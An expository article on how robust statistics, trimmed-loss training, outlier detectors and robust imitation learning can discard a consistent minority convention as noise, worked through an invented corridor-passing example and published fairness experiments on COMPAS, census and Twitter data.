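# How robust learning methods discard minority conventions as noise

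## Why learning methods ignore some of the data

In statistics and machine learning, a robust method is a learning method designed to give nearly the same result when part of the data is bad. Most robust methods do this by giving little or no weight to examples that do not fit the rest. Statisticians began to build the theory in the 1960s, largely to deal with faulty measurements, and engineers now apply methods descended from it to recordings of human behaviour. A small group of people, unlike measuring instruments, can do something differently from everyone else on purpose, and nearly every time, without being wrong. A convention is a way of acting that members of a group follow consistently, where other ways would also work. It is a minority convention if the group supplies less than half of the data. A robust method may therefore discount a minority convention along with the mistakes.

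### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot, from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person took in them. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that this is appealing because people can often show a skill that they could not program. In the simplest variety, behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the person's action from the situation. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

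Training also needs a loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits an example. A common choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the person actually took. If that probability was 77%, the loss is 0.26, and if it was 23%, the loss is 1.47. The program adjusts the policy until the average loss over all examples is as small as possible. A high loss means that the policy gave the action a low probability, whether the person made a mistake or just belongs to a small group that acts differently.

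Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they appear to be pursuing. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway. A program can use recordings of earlier drivers on the ramp to estimate how a typical driver weighs speed against safety, and the car can then plan with those preferences. This approach assumes that one set of preferences will do for all the drivers. Researchers also call the observed person the expert and usually assume that the expert acts optimally. Even under that assumption, many different rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them.

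### Bad data and the breakdown point

Experts sometimes act suboptimally, as when a walker stumbles, and recordings sometimes fail to show what they did, as when a camera loses track of someone. Zare and colleagues note that constant requests for corrections tire the human teacher, who then answers late or incorrectly. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists causes of faulty data, from innocent errors in compiling the data to deliberate poisoning, where an attacker tampers with them.

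A single wrong value can badly distort a mean. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) take five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. The mean is 6.29 and the median, the middle value, is 6.28. If someone misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean jumps to 17.65, far from every number on the list, while the median stays at 6.28.

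The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, that share is one value in n, which is close to zero in a large dataset. For the median, it is about half. In the list of five, two absurd values leave the median within the range of the good ones, but three do not. One half is also the highest breakdown point that any reasonable estimator can have. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) restricts this claim to equivariant estimators, roughly those whose estimate shifts along with the data, because an estimator that always answers 6 can never break down. For equivariant estimators, the guarantee depends on good data being in the majority, because an estimator that follows the majority will follow bad data if most of the data are bad.

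An outlier is a data point that departs from the pattern of the majority, but it isn't necessarily an error. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this by plotting temperature against brightness for 47 stars in one cluster. Four giant stars pull the ordinary regression line so far that it slopes the wrong way. A robust line follows the main group and lies far from the giants, even though they are correct observations of a different kind of star. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points before considering whether to delete them. A program that automatically down-weights examples during training skips that investigation.

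The standard mathematical description of bad data is the contamination model. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of the paper that introduced the approach in 1964, looked for estimators between the mean and the median that would cope best with contaminated bell curves. The model assumes that each data point comes from a good source X with probability 1 − ε and from a bad source N with probability ε, so that the observed distribution is

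P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

The statistician assumes something specific about X, such as that it is a bell curve, but assumes nothing about N. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) let an adversary choose N so that their guarantees hold in the worst case, and they aim to fit only the uncorrupted data. Imitation learning has adopted the same goal. For example, the method in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) aims to keep only the demonstrations that can lead to the optimal policy, which is sensible when there is one optimal policy.

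### Two conventions in one corridor

Suppose a company wants a robot to pass oncoming people in a corridor, and records 100 people demonstrating how. Eighty of them pass on the left 95% of the time, and the other twenty pass on the right 95% of the time. Neither side is safer, the remaining 5% of passes in each group are slips, and everyone contributes the same number of passes. On average, every 100 recorded passes should then break down as follows:

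| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 left-keepers | 76 | 4 |
| 20 right-keepers | 1 | 19 |
| Everyone | 77 | 23 |

Plain behavioural cloning fits a single policy to all of this data, and that policy passes left with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, or 77% of the time. It learns this figure because training minimises the log loss. A policy that passes left with probability p has an average loss of −0.77 ln p − 0.23 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.77. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *Transcendence* that when all contributors supply equal shares of the data, the policy with the lowest log loss is the average of their individual policies.

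Plain imitation therefore preserves the minority convention in diluted form. The robot passes on the right 23 times in 100, and 19 of those 23 come from the right-keepers' habit. But no demonstrator behaves like the robot, which switches sides unpredictably, whereas each person nearly always kept to the same side. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) proves more generally that a single shared policy fits as well as a model that allows for differences between demonstrators only if all of them act alike. Inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data would have the same problem, because it would treat the data as coming from one walker with a mild preference for the left, which nobody in the corridor has.

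The 77% figure also depends on the robot choosing its side at random, in proportion to the learned probabilities. Designers can make a system favour its most probable action by lowering a setting called the temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at low temperature in effect takes a majority vote among the people who supplied its data. By their formula, a temperature of 0.1 cuts the robot's rightward passes from 23% to under half a percent, and at zero it always goes left. In their experiments, a model trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, because the vote cancelled individual blunders. But some chess moves are better than others, whereas neither side of the corridor is inherently better. There the vote removes nineteen passes that the walkers intended along with four slips.

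The median produces the same outcome. If left is recorded as 1 and right as 0, the mean of the recorded passes is 0.77 and their median is 1. The median ignores a fifth of the population here, just as it ignored a misplaced decimal point in the list of lengths.

The contamination model fits the corridor recordings exactly. If X is a source that goes left 95% of the time, N is one that goes left 5% of the time, and ε is 0.2, the formula gives 77% left. Under this model, the recordings are 80% good data and 20% corruption. N can be any source, including twenty people with a settled habit, and the formula has no term for whether N is internally consistent.

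Faulty recordings could produce the same totals as a minority convention. Suppose all 100 demonstrators are left-keepers, but the tracking software swaps left and right in a random fifth of the recordings. The pooled data again show 77% left and 23% right. A method that recovers the 95% figure corrects the recordings in this case but erases a convention in the other. With a minority convention, the same twenty people are recorded passing on the right, whereas with faulty software everyone is now and then, but only a method that keeps track of individuals can use this difference. The contamination model in its usual form does not keep track of them. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes a separate random draw for each observation that decides whether it is an inlier or an outlier. Even if each person's whole record were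 treated as a single observation, the right-keepers would be 20% of the observations and the model would fit just as well.

Longer recordings would not help either. Diakonikolas and Kane show that two different good sources, each paired with a suitable bad one, can produce exactly the same mixture, so no algorithm can tell which good source is the real one. With ε fixed at 0.2, the good source in the corridor might go left 96.25% of the time while the bad one always goes right, or it might go left 71.25% of the time while the bad one always goes left. Both mixtures go left 77% of the time, and any good source between these two can also be paired with a bad one to give 77%. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states that consistent estimation is impossible under a constant share of contamination, meaning that the error does not shrink to zero however much data arrives. *How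 Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) adds that the problem has no solution without further assumptions about the good source.

One such assumption is Diakonikolas and Kane's requirement that ε be less than one half. Without it, one could call the right-keepers the good source, set ε to 0.8 and get the same 77%. The left-keepers count as the signal only because there are more of them, since nothing else in the description favours them.

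### Habits, minorities and red lights

The corridor example is invented, but real pedestrians also tend to favour one side when they pass each other. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues had forty people walk up and down a corridor in a Bordeaux hospital. Walkers tended slightly to the right when they met a standing person, and much more strongly when both people were moving. Moussaïd and colleagues interpreted this preference as a convention. Both sides are equivalent at first, but two walkers avoid each other more easily if they favour the same side, so a small early lead for one side reinforces itself. Different regions can therefore settle on different sides, and walkers in Japan tend to the left. Reports about Korea conflict. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation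 in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) groups Korea with Japan, whereas *Go left or right?* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2019) cites a later study in which more Koreans preferred the right.

The clean division into two camps is the less realistic part of the example. Xiao and colleagues had 64 people in Beijing repeatedly cross a circle to the opposite point, and in 68.75% of 960 crossings the walker went round on the right. One person went left every time and five went right every time, which is far more consistent walkers than chance would produce if everybody had the same tendency. Most people went left on some crossings and right on others. The data fit neither two fixed camps nor a uniform crowd, so data from real walkers will probably be less clear-cut than the example's 95%.

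Once most people keep to one side, that side may have a practical advantage. Xiao and colleagues found signs that walkers on the dominant side got through more efficiently, and designers already act on this idea. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, lists passing on the dominant side as a requirement, and several existing systems keep right. The advantage is a good reason for a robot among left-keepers to keep left, but it doesn't make the right-keepers mistaken, because it would reverse in a building where they were the majority. The same review mentions people who walk on the unusual side because they are about to turn left.

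The right-keepers are a minority in the data, but that doesn't tell us their standing in society. They might be twenty visiting surgeons, for example. A left-keeping visitor from Japan would be in the minority in recordings from Bordeaux but in the majority at home. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, distinguish statistical minorities, which outlier detectors are designed to find, from societal minorities, which are defined by traits such as race or age, and warn against conflating them. In their simulation of two groups, as the gap in size widened, the smaller group received higher outlier scores and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. The two kinds of minority frequently coincide because societal minorities often supply few examples. But group size alone caused the effect in the simulation, so a privileged group that supplies little data can be affected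 too.

Consistency does not turn every habit into a convention, either. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* reports observations of people crossing the road at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. Crossing is much riskier at a red light, since an approaching driver has the right of way and may take less care. Suppose that 20 of 100 demonstrators regularly crossed at red. Their records could make up the same share of the data as those of the right-keepers and be just as regular. But crossing at red does not work as well as waiting. For a robot that has to cross safely, it is demonstrator error, an action that departs from what the task requires, however consistently the group repeats it. A robust method would be right to discard those crossings, but the danger would play no part in the decision. If 80 of the 100 had crossed at red,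 the same method would have discarded the records of the people who waited.

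## Trimmed losses and outlier detectors

The most direct way to protect a model from bad data is to remove suspicious examples and train on the rest. Trimming fits the model only to the examples with the lowest training loss. An outlier detector scores how unusual each record looks, regardless of the task the model will later learn. Both the loss and the outlier score tend to be high for people in a small group with its own convention.

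### Keeping only the data that fit best

Trimming began in regression, where a statistician fits a line to a set of points. Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to all the points, so a few giant stars could tilt it. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of only the h smallest squared distances, where h is usually between half the points and all of them. The remaining points have no effect on the line. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021), Roh, Whang and colleagues trace today's practice of dropping high-loss examples to Rousseeuw.

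Shen and Sanghavi extended the idea to other models and losses in 2019, under the name iterative trimmed loss minimization. The designer first states a clean fraction τ, which is the share of the data they believe to be good. With n examples, the aim is to find a subset S and model settings θ that together give the smallest total loss:

min over θ and S of Σ ℓ_θ(s), summed over the examples s in S, where S contains ⌊τn⌋ examples (τn rounded down).

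Trying every subset is hopeless, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 examples from 100. The procedure alternates between two easier problems instead:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the loss of every example, including any dropped earlier.
3. Keep the ⌊τn⌋ examples with the lowest loss.
4. Retrain on those and return to step 2, stopping when the kept set no longer changes.

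Step 3 finds the best subset for the current model, and step 4 finds the best model for that subset. Neither step can raise the total loss of the kept examples, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best subset overall.

### Trimming the corridor recordings

In a typical sample of 100 passes from the corridor, 77 are to the left and 23 to the right. With τ set to 0.8, the true share of left-keepers, the program has to keep 80 passes. Under the 77% policy that plain imitation learns, the rightward passes have the higher loss, so the program keeps all 77 leftward passes and three rightward ones. Those three are chosen at random, because all the rightward passes have the same loss. On average, the 20 dropped passes include 16.5 by right-keepers and 3.5 by left-keepers, which is about 83% of the right-keepers' passes and about 4% of the left-keepers'.

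Retraining on the 80 remaining passes gives a policy that goes left 77 times in 80, or 96.25% of the time. Rightward passes now have a loss of 3.28 and leftward ones 0.04, so another round doesn't change the policy. The starting model doesn't affect this result. If it gave going right a much higher probability, the program would first keep all 23 rightward passes and 57 leftward ones. Retraining would then give a policy that goes left 71% of the time, and the next round would raise that to 96%.

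The trimmed policy goes left 96.25% of the time, slightly more often than the left-keepers. This is the highest rate that the contamination model allowed for the good source, so trimming is equivalent to assuming that all the bad passes went right.

A better estimate of the error rate would not solve the problem. Slips make up 5% of all passes, so a designer who knew this rate might set τ to 0.95. The program would then drop five rightward passes. On average, four of these would be right-keepers' habitual passes and one would be a left-keeper's slip. The program would never drop a right-keeper's slip, because those slips went left and have a low loss.

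| Clean fraction τ | Policy goes left | Left-keepers' passes dropped | Right-keepers' passes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 2% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 4% | 83% |
| 0.77 | 100% | 5% | 95% |

The company could also trim whole people, by dropping the twenty demonstrators with the highest average loss. Under the 77% policy, a left-keeper's average loss is 0.32 and a right-keeper's is 1.41. If each person contributes a reasonable number of passes, chance will hardly ever close that gap, so all twenty right-keepers are dropped. Retraining then gives a policy that goes left 95% of the time, as a left-keeper does. The other 5% comes from the left-keepers' slips, which stay in the data because their records are kept whole. Tracking individuals could have helped the company discover the right-keepers' convention, but here the company only uses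 it to remove the convention more thoroughly.

The right-keepers' passes have a high loss because the model has one policy for everybody. If all the right-keepers, and nobody else, wore visitor badges, and the model could use the badge as an input, then after training on all the data it would go left 5% of the time for people with badges and 95% of the time for the others. Slips in both groups would have a loss of 3.00 and intended passes a loss of 0.05, so trimming at τ = 0.95 would remove exactly the five slips. Trimming can therefore work as intended if the model has learned the minority convention before the first cut.

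### High losses in a small group

Roh and colleagues looked for this effect in the COMPAS data, 5,278 records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered about defendants in the United States. They split the records into four sets by outcome and gender, and trained a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The smallest set had the highest average loss at every stage of training. They inferred from the losses that trimming would discard this set the most, but did not count the dropped records.

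They then deliberately flipped some of the training labels, choosing the flips that would hurt accuracy most, and told the trimming procedure the true clean fraction. They measured fairness by two gaps, which are both zero for a perfectly fair model:

- The demographic parity gap compares how often the model predicts reoffending for each gender with how often it does so for everyone. The larger of the two differences is the gap.
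- The equalized odds gap makes the same comparison separately among people who did reoffend and people who did not, and takes the largest difference.

Over a range of noise rates, trimming raised accuracy but widened the equalized odds and demographic parity gaps. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.6%, so even the better model did little better than chance. The equalized odds gap grew from 0.123 to 0.145, and the demographic parity gap grew only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.094.

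Their other experiments show that the pattern is less general. They also used artificial data and census records, where the task is to predict income. In some runs they flipped only one group's labels. The table gives each gap before and after trimming, with 10% of the labels flipped in every case.

| Data | Labels flipped | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | In any group | 0.123 → 0.145 | 0.093 → 0.094 |
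| COMPAS | In one group | 0.668 → 0.573 | 0.648 → 0.547 |
| Census | In any group | 0.070 → 0.087 | 0.073 → 0.092 |
| Census | In one group | 0.095 → 0.144 | 0.127 → 0.105 |
| Artificial | In any group | 0.557 → 0.424 | 0.400 → 0.380 |
| Artificial | In one group | 0.405 → 0.315 | 0.300 → 0.287 |

Trimming narrowed seven of the twelve gaps. Most of the improvements in the two real datasets came when the false labels were concentrated in one group, which makes sense because removing them should help that group. Trimming is more likely to hurt a group whose records are correct but hard for the model to fit. A designer can't tell from the loss alone which situation they are in.

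The experiments are also only indirect evidence about conventions. Reoffending is not a convention, and a small set of defendants can have high losses because the available features predict their behaviour badly. The COMPAS result supports one step of the corridor argument, that a small group in real data can have the highest losses and so be removed first.

### Trimming under group quotas

Roh and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much of the kept data any one group can take up. Let y be the label of an example and z its group. For each combination of label and group, they set a cap λ(y,z), and for each label the caps add up to 1. The program still looks for the examples with the lowest total loss, but under two constraints:

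- It keeps at most τn examples in total.
- Among the kept examples with label y, at most a share λ(y,z) may come from group z.

Once a large group has reached its cap, the method excludes its next example, even if that example has a lower loss than the small group's examples. Roh and colleagues use caps because exact shares could be impossible to meet. If a group's quota for a label were half and the group had no examples with that label, no selection would satisfy the quota.

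Finding the best selection is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items without exceeding several limits at once. Exact algorithms are too slow to run inside a training loop, so Roh and colleagues use a greedy one. It sorts all examples from lowest to highest loss, goes down the list once, and keeps each example that breaks no constraint. If a group still falls short of its cap, the algorithm gives that group's examples extra weight, so that the group counts as much as if it had reached the cap.

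The caps also change during training. To equalise the odds, the program compares the average loss of the two groups among examples with the same label, then slightly raises the cap of the group with the higher loss. That group can then keep more of its examples, whereas plain trimming removes examples with high loss. Within each group, the program still selects the examples with the lowest loss.

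With 10% of the COMPAS labels flipped, this method cut the equalized odds gap from 0.145 under plain trimming to 0.044, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 52.1%. In a separate run aimed at demographic parity, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.094 to 0.025 and accuracy rose slightly, to 54.4%. When Roh and colleagues removed the quotas but kept the extra weights, the equalized odds gap was 0.110. With the quotas but no weights, it was 0.152, no better than plain trimming. On the artificial data, most of the benefit came from the weights, which count the small group's surviving examples more heavily. The weights alone cut the gap from 0.424 to 0.070, and adding the quotas lowered it only to 0.064.

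A competing method called FR-Train was much more accurate, at 62.0%, with an equalized odds gap of 0.074, but it used a separate set of records with correct labels. When Roh and colleagues gave it a set as noisy as the training data, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. A small amount of trustworthy data may therefore help more than a good selection rule. In the corridor, though, it is unclear what trustworthy data would be, because someone would first have to decide whether passing on the right counts as correct.

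Quotas would preserve the right-keepers' share of the corridor data, but they wouldn't identify the errors. Suppose the company used a simpler quota and dropped the fifth of each group's passes with the highest loss. The left-keepers would lose 16 of their 80 passes, including all four slips. The right-keepers would lose four of their 20 passes, all of them intended, and keep their one slip. The retrained policy would go left 65 times in 80, or 81% of the time, so the robot's behavior would still match neither group's.

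The method also requires a group label for every training example. Roh and colleagues used gender, which their datasets record. The company would have to record which of its demonstrators keep right, or at least something closely related, such as where each person grew up. If it grouped people by gender, and the right-keepers were spread evenly between men and women, both groups would have the same average loss. The quotas would then have no imbalance to correct, and trimming would remove the right-keepers from each group.

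### Scoring unusualness without a task

Many outlier detectors do not use a task loss. A common kind uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. The outlier score of a record X is its reconstruction error, ‖X − G(X)‖², where G(X) is the rebuilt version. Training minimises the sum of these errors over all records. A small group contributes few terms to that sum, so the total can be low even if the network rebuilds the group's records badly.

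A very crude detector shows how strongly group size can affect outlier scores. It describes each person in the corridor by the share of their passes that went left, which is 0.95 for a left-keeper and 0.05 for a right-keeper, and it has to reconstruct everyone with the same number. The average, 0.77, gives the smallest total squared error. A left-keeper then scores (0.95 − 0.77)² = 0.03 and a right-keeper scores (0.05 − 0.77)² = 0.52, which is 16 times as high. If the groups were equal in size, everybody would score 0.20. If only five of the 100 people kept right, their scores would be 361 times those of the others. The right-keepers behave the same way in all three cases, and their scores differ only because the average changes.

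Real autoencoders can learn several patterns, but the same pressure remains. It would explain why, in a simulation by Shekhar and colleagues, a group's outlier scores rose as its share of the data fell. They also ran an ordinary autoencoder on Twitter posts, using a language model to guess whether each post was in African-American or mainstream dialect. Four fifths of the posts were in the larger group, and they sampled the posts so that 5% of each group's were abusive. The detector flagged 10.2% of the smaller group's posts and 3.7% of the larger group's, although it had no access to the dialect labels.

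Another family of detectors compares each record only with its nearest neighbours. The best known, the local outlier factor, estimates the density around a record from the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, then divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the record. A score near 1 means that the record's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a much higher score means that they are much sparser.

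Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, describe two opposite ways that scoring records by distance to their nearest neighbours can treat a minority differently. Suppose a dataset is 75% male and the distance measure tends to place people of the same gender close together. A man then has many similar records around him. A woman who is just as unusual has fewer, so her nearest neighbours are further away and her score is higher. But if the distance measure places members of a minority close together and far from everyone else, they form a tight cluster and the detector will not flag them.

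The twenty right-keepers would probably be in the second situation. With k set to 5, each right-keeper's five nearest neighbours are other right-keepers with almost the same habit, so all twenty would score about 1. If there were only five right-keepers, each would have just four others nearby, so its fifth neighbour would be a distant left-keeper and its score would jump. Having more than k members protects the group, whatever its share of the data. This detector could miss six right-keepers among 10,000 people, whereas the crude one above would give them enormous scores.

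A local detector is therefore less likely to flag twenty people who all do the same unusual thing, because they form a cluster, than twenty people who are each unusual in a different way. But people who share a mistake can also form a cluster. Six left-keepers whose recordings all came from the same reversed camera would do so, as would people who regularly cross the road at a red light.

### How many good records a filter removes

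Testing whether a detector wrongly discards a minority is difficult when nobody knows which records are bad. In *Picket*, Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) avoided this problem by corrupting 20% of the records in census data and a marketing survey of households, then having four detectors each remove 20%. Because the two percentages match, every clean record that a detector removed left a corrupted one in the data.

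For each attribute, such as language or race, Liu and colleagues put the most common values into a majority group until it covered more than 80% of the records. The remaining values formed the minority group. The researchers computed the share of each group's clean records that the detector kept, and subtracted the majority's share from the minority's. A negative result means the detector discarded clean records from the minority at a higher rate.

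The four detectors measure unusualness in different ways. An isolation forest rates a record as more unusual when fewer random splits of the data are needed to separate it from all the others. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data. A robust variational autoencoder is an autoencoder variant that tolerates some bad training records. Picket, built by Liu and colleagues, hides each field of a record in turn and tries to predict it from the other fields. The table shows some of the differences, in percentage points, when the corruption was random.

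| Attribute | Isolation forest | One-class support vector machine | Robust autoencoder | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (survey) | −56 | −47 | −8 | −37 |
| Race (census) | −45 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Ethnicity (survey) | −18 | −23 | −8 | −6 |
| Marital status (survey) | −5 | −8 | −2 | −14 |
| Age (survey) | +7 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

For language, the isolation forest kept at most 44% of the minority's clean records, even if it kept all of the majority's. Liu and colleagues tested the four detectors on twelve attributes under both random and systematic corruption. In 84 of the 96 comparisons, the minority lost a larger share of its clean records than the majority did.

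However, the size of the loss varied greatly. Liu and colleagues write that Picket's difference was below five points for most attributes, but in their own figures this is true of only 12 of its 24 comparisons. The robust autoencoder had much smaller differences for language and marital status. Each minority group made up less than a fifth of the data, so group size can't explain why Picket lost 37 points on language and almost nothing on age. Presumably the loss also depends on how much the groups differ in the rest of their records. A household that speaks a rare language may differ from the others in several recorded ways at once, and each difference adds to its score.

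This is the most direct evidence that filters designed to catch errors remove correct records from small groups, because Liu and colleagues knew which records they had damaged. However, they treated all the original records as clean, so any errors already in the data would make the comparison less accurate. The minority groups were also collections of rare values, and their members may have had nothing else in common. The filters might remove fewer or more correct records from a group that shares one convention.

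Some of Picket's design choices could be risky for such a group. Picket assumes that fewer than half of the records are corrupt, and it removes suspicious records early in training, before the network has had time to fit the unusual ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, early removal caught more corrupted records than waiting until training had finished. But a network may also need longer to learn a rare convention than a common one, in which case early removal would also discard records that follow the rare convention. Picket also removes records with an unusually low loss to defend against deliberately poisoned data, which tend to be concentrated in a few places and easy to fit. A group's records could therefore also be removed for being very regular.

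### Equalising the flags

Shekhar and colleagues' correction, FairOD, trains the autoencoder to flag equal shares of each group. It adds two terms to the usual reconstruction loss:

L = α L_base + (1 − α) L_SP + γ L_GF.

L_base is the reconstruction error. L_SP is the strength of the correlation between people's outlier scores and their group membership, so minimising it pushes the groups' average scores together. With this term alone, the detector could equalise the flag rates by flagging members of one group at random, which Shekhar and colleagues call laziness. L_GF guards against this by penalising changes to the uncorrected detector's ranking within each group, especially near the top. The designer sets α and γ to balance the three terms.

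A simpler solution would be to rank each group separately and flag the top 5% of each. Shekhar and colleagues reject this because it uses a person's group when deciding about that person, which is illegal in some settings. FairOD needs group labels during training but can then score new people without them.

On the Twitter data, FairOD brought the flag rates to 5.3% for the smaller group and 4.9% for the larger one. On one artificial dataset, the uncorrected detector had flagged 12.8% of the smaller group and 2.6% of the larger, and FairOD flagged exactly 5% of each. But on credit-card records grouped by age, FairOD barely changed the rates, which went from 6.4% and 4.5% to 6.6% and 4.7%. This doesn't fit well with Shekhar and colleagues' claim that the method achieves parity consistently across datasets.

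The correction did little harm to accuracy in most of the tests. Shekhar and colleagues measured the probability that a detector ranks a true outlier above an ordinary record, which would be 50% by chance. In the artificial dataset, this probability rose from 92% to 96% for the smaller group. Precision near the top of the ranking improved for that group but fell somewhat for the larger one. In the Twitter data, the probability stayed around 57% for the larger group and rose from 55% to 57% for the smaller, so FairOD mostly spread the flags of a poor detector more evenly. They had also built their datasets so that true outliers were equally common in both groups, and equal flag rates are harder to justify if one group makes more errors.

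FairOD assumes that the original ranking within each group is accurate, but in the corridor it isn't. Suppose the company applied the same idea to the crude detector above, keeping its ranking within each group and removing the highest-scoring fifth. Scores depend on distance from the 77% average, so a right-keeper who never went left would score 0.59, while one who went left a tenth of the time would score 0.45. The company would therefore remove the four right-keepers who followed their convention most strictly.

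FairLOF, Deepak P and Abraham's correction for the local outlier factor, adjusts the distances between people in different groups. It shrinks these distances if the uncorrected detector flags too few members of the largest group, and stretches them if the detector flags too many. The adjustment is larger for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups, but smaller for people whose own group is rare. Deepak P and Abraham reduced it for rare groups because members of a tiny group nearly always have neighbours from other groups, so their scores would otherwise be overcorrected.

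This leaves little correction for a very small group. In the version of the corridor with five right-keepers, if the uncorrected detector flags exactly those five, even the strongest setting in FairLOF's formula would shrink their distances to the left-keepers by less than a tenth. The five would still be far from everyone else, and the detector would almost certainly flag them again.

Deepak P and Abraham tested FairLOF on four datasets about people. They limited how much the correction could change the set of flagged records, keeping its overlap with the original set (shared records divided by all records in either set) near 0.9 in a milder setting and 0.8 in a stronger one. On average, one measure of the mismatch between each group's share of the flagged records and its share of the whole dataset fell by about 30%, and a second measure fell by 12% and 22% at the two settings. Stronger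 correction did not always help. On a survey about the use of Wikipedia in universities, the first measure improved by 54% at the milder setting but only 14% at the stronger one. The datasets did not record which people were true outliers, so they judged quality by agreement with the uncorrected detector, which can show how little the correction changes but not whether the original flags were right.

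Designers often combine several detectors, and correcting each one separately takes a lot of work. *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) leaves the detectors alone and changes only the weights used to combine them. The method looks for weights that keep the combined scores close to the originals while reducing the differences between the groups' average scores. It gives more importance to preserving high scores, on the assumption that the original ensemble was good at finding outliers. If that ensemble had wrongly given high scores to people with an unusual habit, this emphasis would help preserve the mistake.

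All these corrections need somebody to choose the groups beforehand. Deepak P and Abraham consider a quota of flags per group simple and effective for a single attribute with a few values. But they point out that 200 nationalities and ten ethnicities make 2,000 combinations, while a practical list of outliers may have room for only a few hundred people. Most combinations could then have no place on the list, however unusual their members were. A company that didn't know what distinguishes right-keepers from left-keepers could likewise divide its records into ever finer groups and still miss the grouping that mattered.

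## Imitation methods that assume an expert majority

Trimming and outlier detectors work on any kind of data. Researchers have also built robust methods specifically for demonstrations, and most of these rely on the expert-majority assumption, that more than half of the demonstrations come from the behaviour to be learned. This assumption replaces labels that are expensive to collect. Some earlier methods needed a person to rank the demonstrations by quality, or to estimate, for some of them, the probability that an expert had produced them. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) wanted to do without such labels. Labels could have helped the right-keepers, because a person who saw nothing wrong with passing on the right could have rated both groups equally.

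### How RIL-Co finds the expert

Tangkaratt and colleagues' method, RIL-Co, treats the recorded pairs of situation and action as a mixture:

ρ′ = αρ_E + (1 − α)ρ_N, with 0.5 < α < 1.

Here ρ_E is the distribution of pairs that the expert policy produces, ρ_N is the same for a non-expert policy, and α is the expert's share. This is the contamination model with ε = 1 − α. The designer needs to know only that α is above one half.

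Ordinary imitation would fit the whole mixture, which in the corridor means passing left 77% of the time. RIL-Co avoids this by training a classifier alongside the policy. The classifier gives each pair a score g, which should be positive for expert behaviour and negative for non-expert behaviour. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier learns to give high scores to the demonstrations and low scores to a comparison set. Half the weight in the comparison set goes to demonstrations suspected of being non-expert, and half to the policy's own actions.
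2. The policy learns, by trial and error, to take actions that the classifier scores highly.

The demonstrations include non-expert pairs, so the classifier receives some wrong labels. RIL-Co handles them with a symmetric loss. Unlike the ordinary log loss, a symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = c for a constant c, so the penalty for a pair under the wrong label is c minus its penalty under the right one. Wrong labels therefore cancel some of the right ones without pulling the classifier towards a different answer.

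Let κ be the share of expert behaviour in the policy's own actions, which should rise from about 0 to 1 during training. Tangkaratt and colleagues show that the classifier's average loss on this muddled data equals

(α − κ/2) × (its loss at separating expert from non-expert) + a constant.

As long as α − κ/2 is positive, the classifier that does best on the noisy data also best separates the expert from the non-expert. κ is 1 by the end of training, so α must be above one half. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that, with such a classifier, the best policy is exactly the expert's.

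With 80 left-keepers in the corridor, α − κ/2 falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over the course of training. With 51, it falls from 0.51 to 0.01. It stays positive in both cases, so under the theorem the robot passes left 95% of the time in both. If two of the 51 switched sides, the right-keepers would become the expert and the robot would pass right 95% of the time. However, the theorem describes unlimited data. With a finite number of recordings, a factor of 0.01 would leave a very faint signal, so a narrow majority would be less decisive in practice.

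These methods also define the majority by recorded pairs rather than by people. If each of the twenty right-keepers in the original example contributed five times as many passes as each left-keeper, they would supply 56% of the data, and their behavior would be treated as the expert's.

### Suspects and rewards

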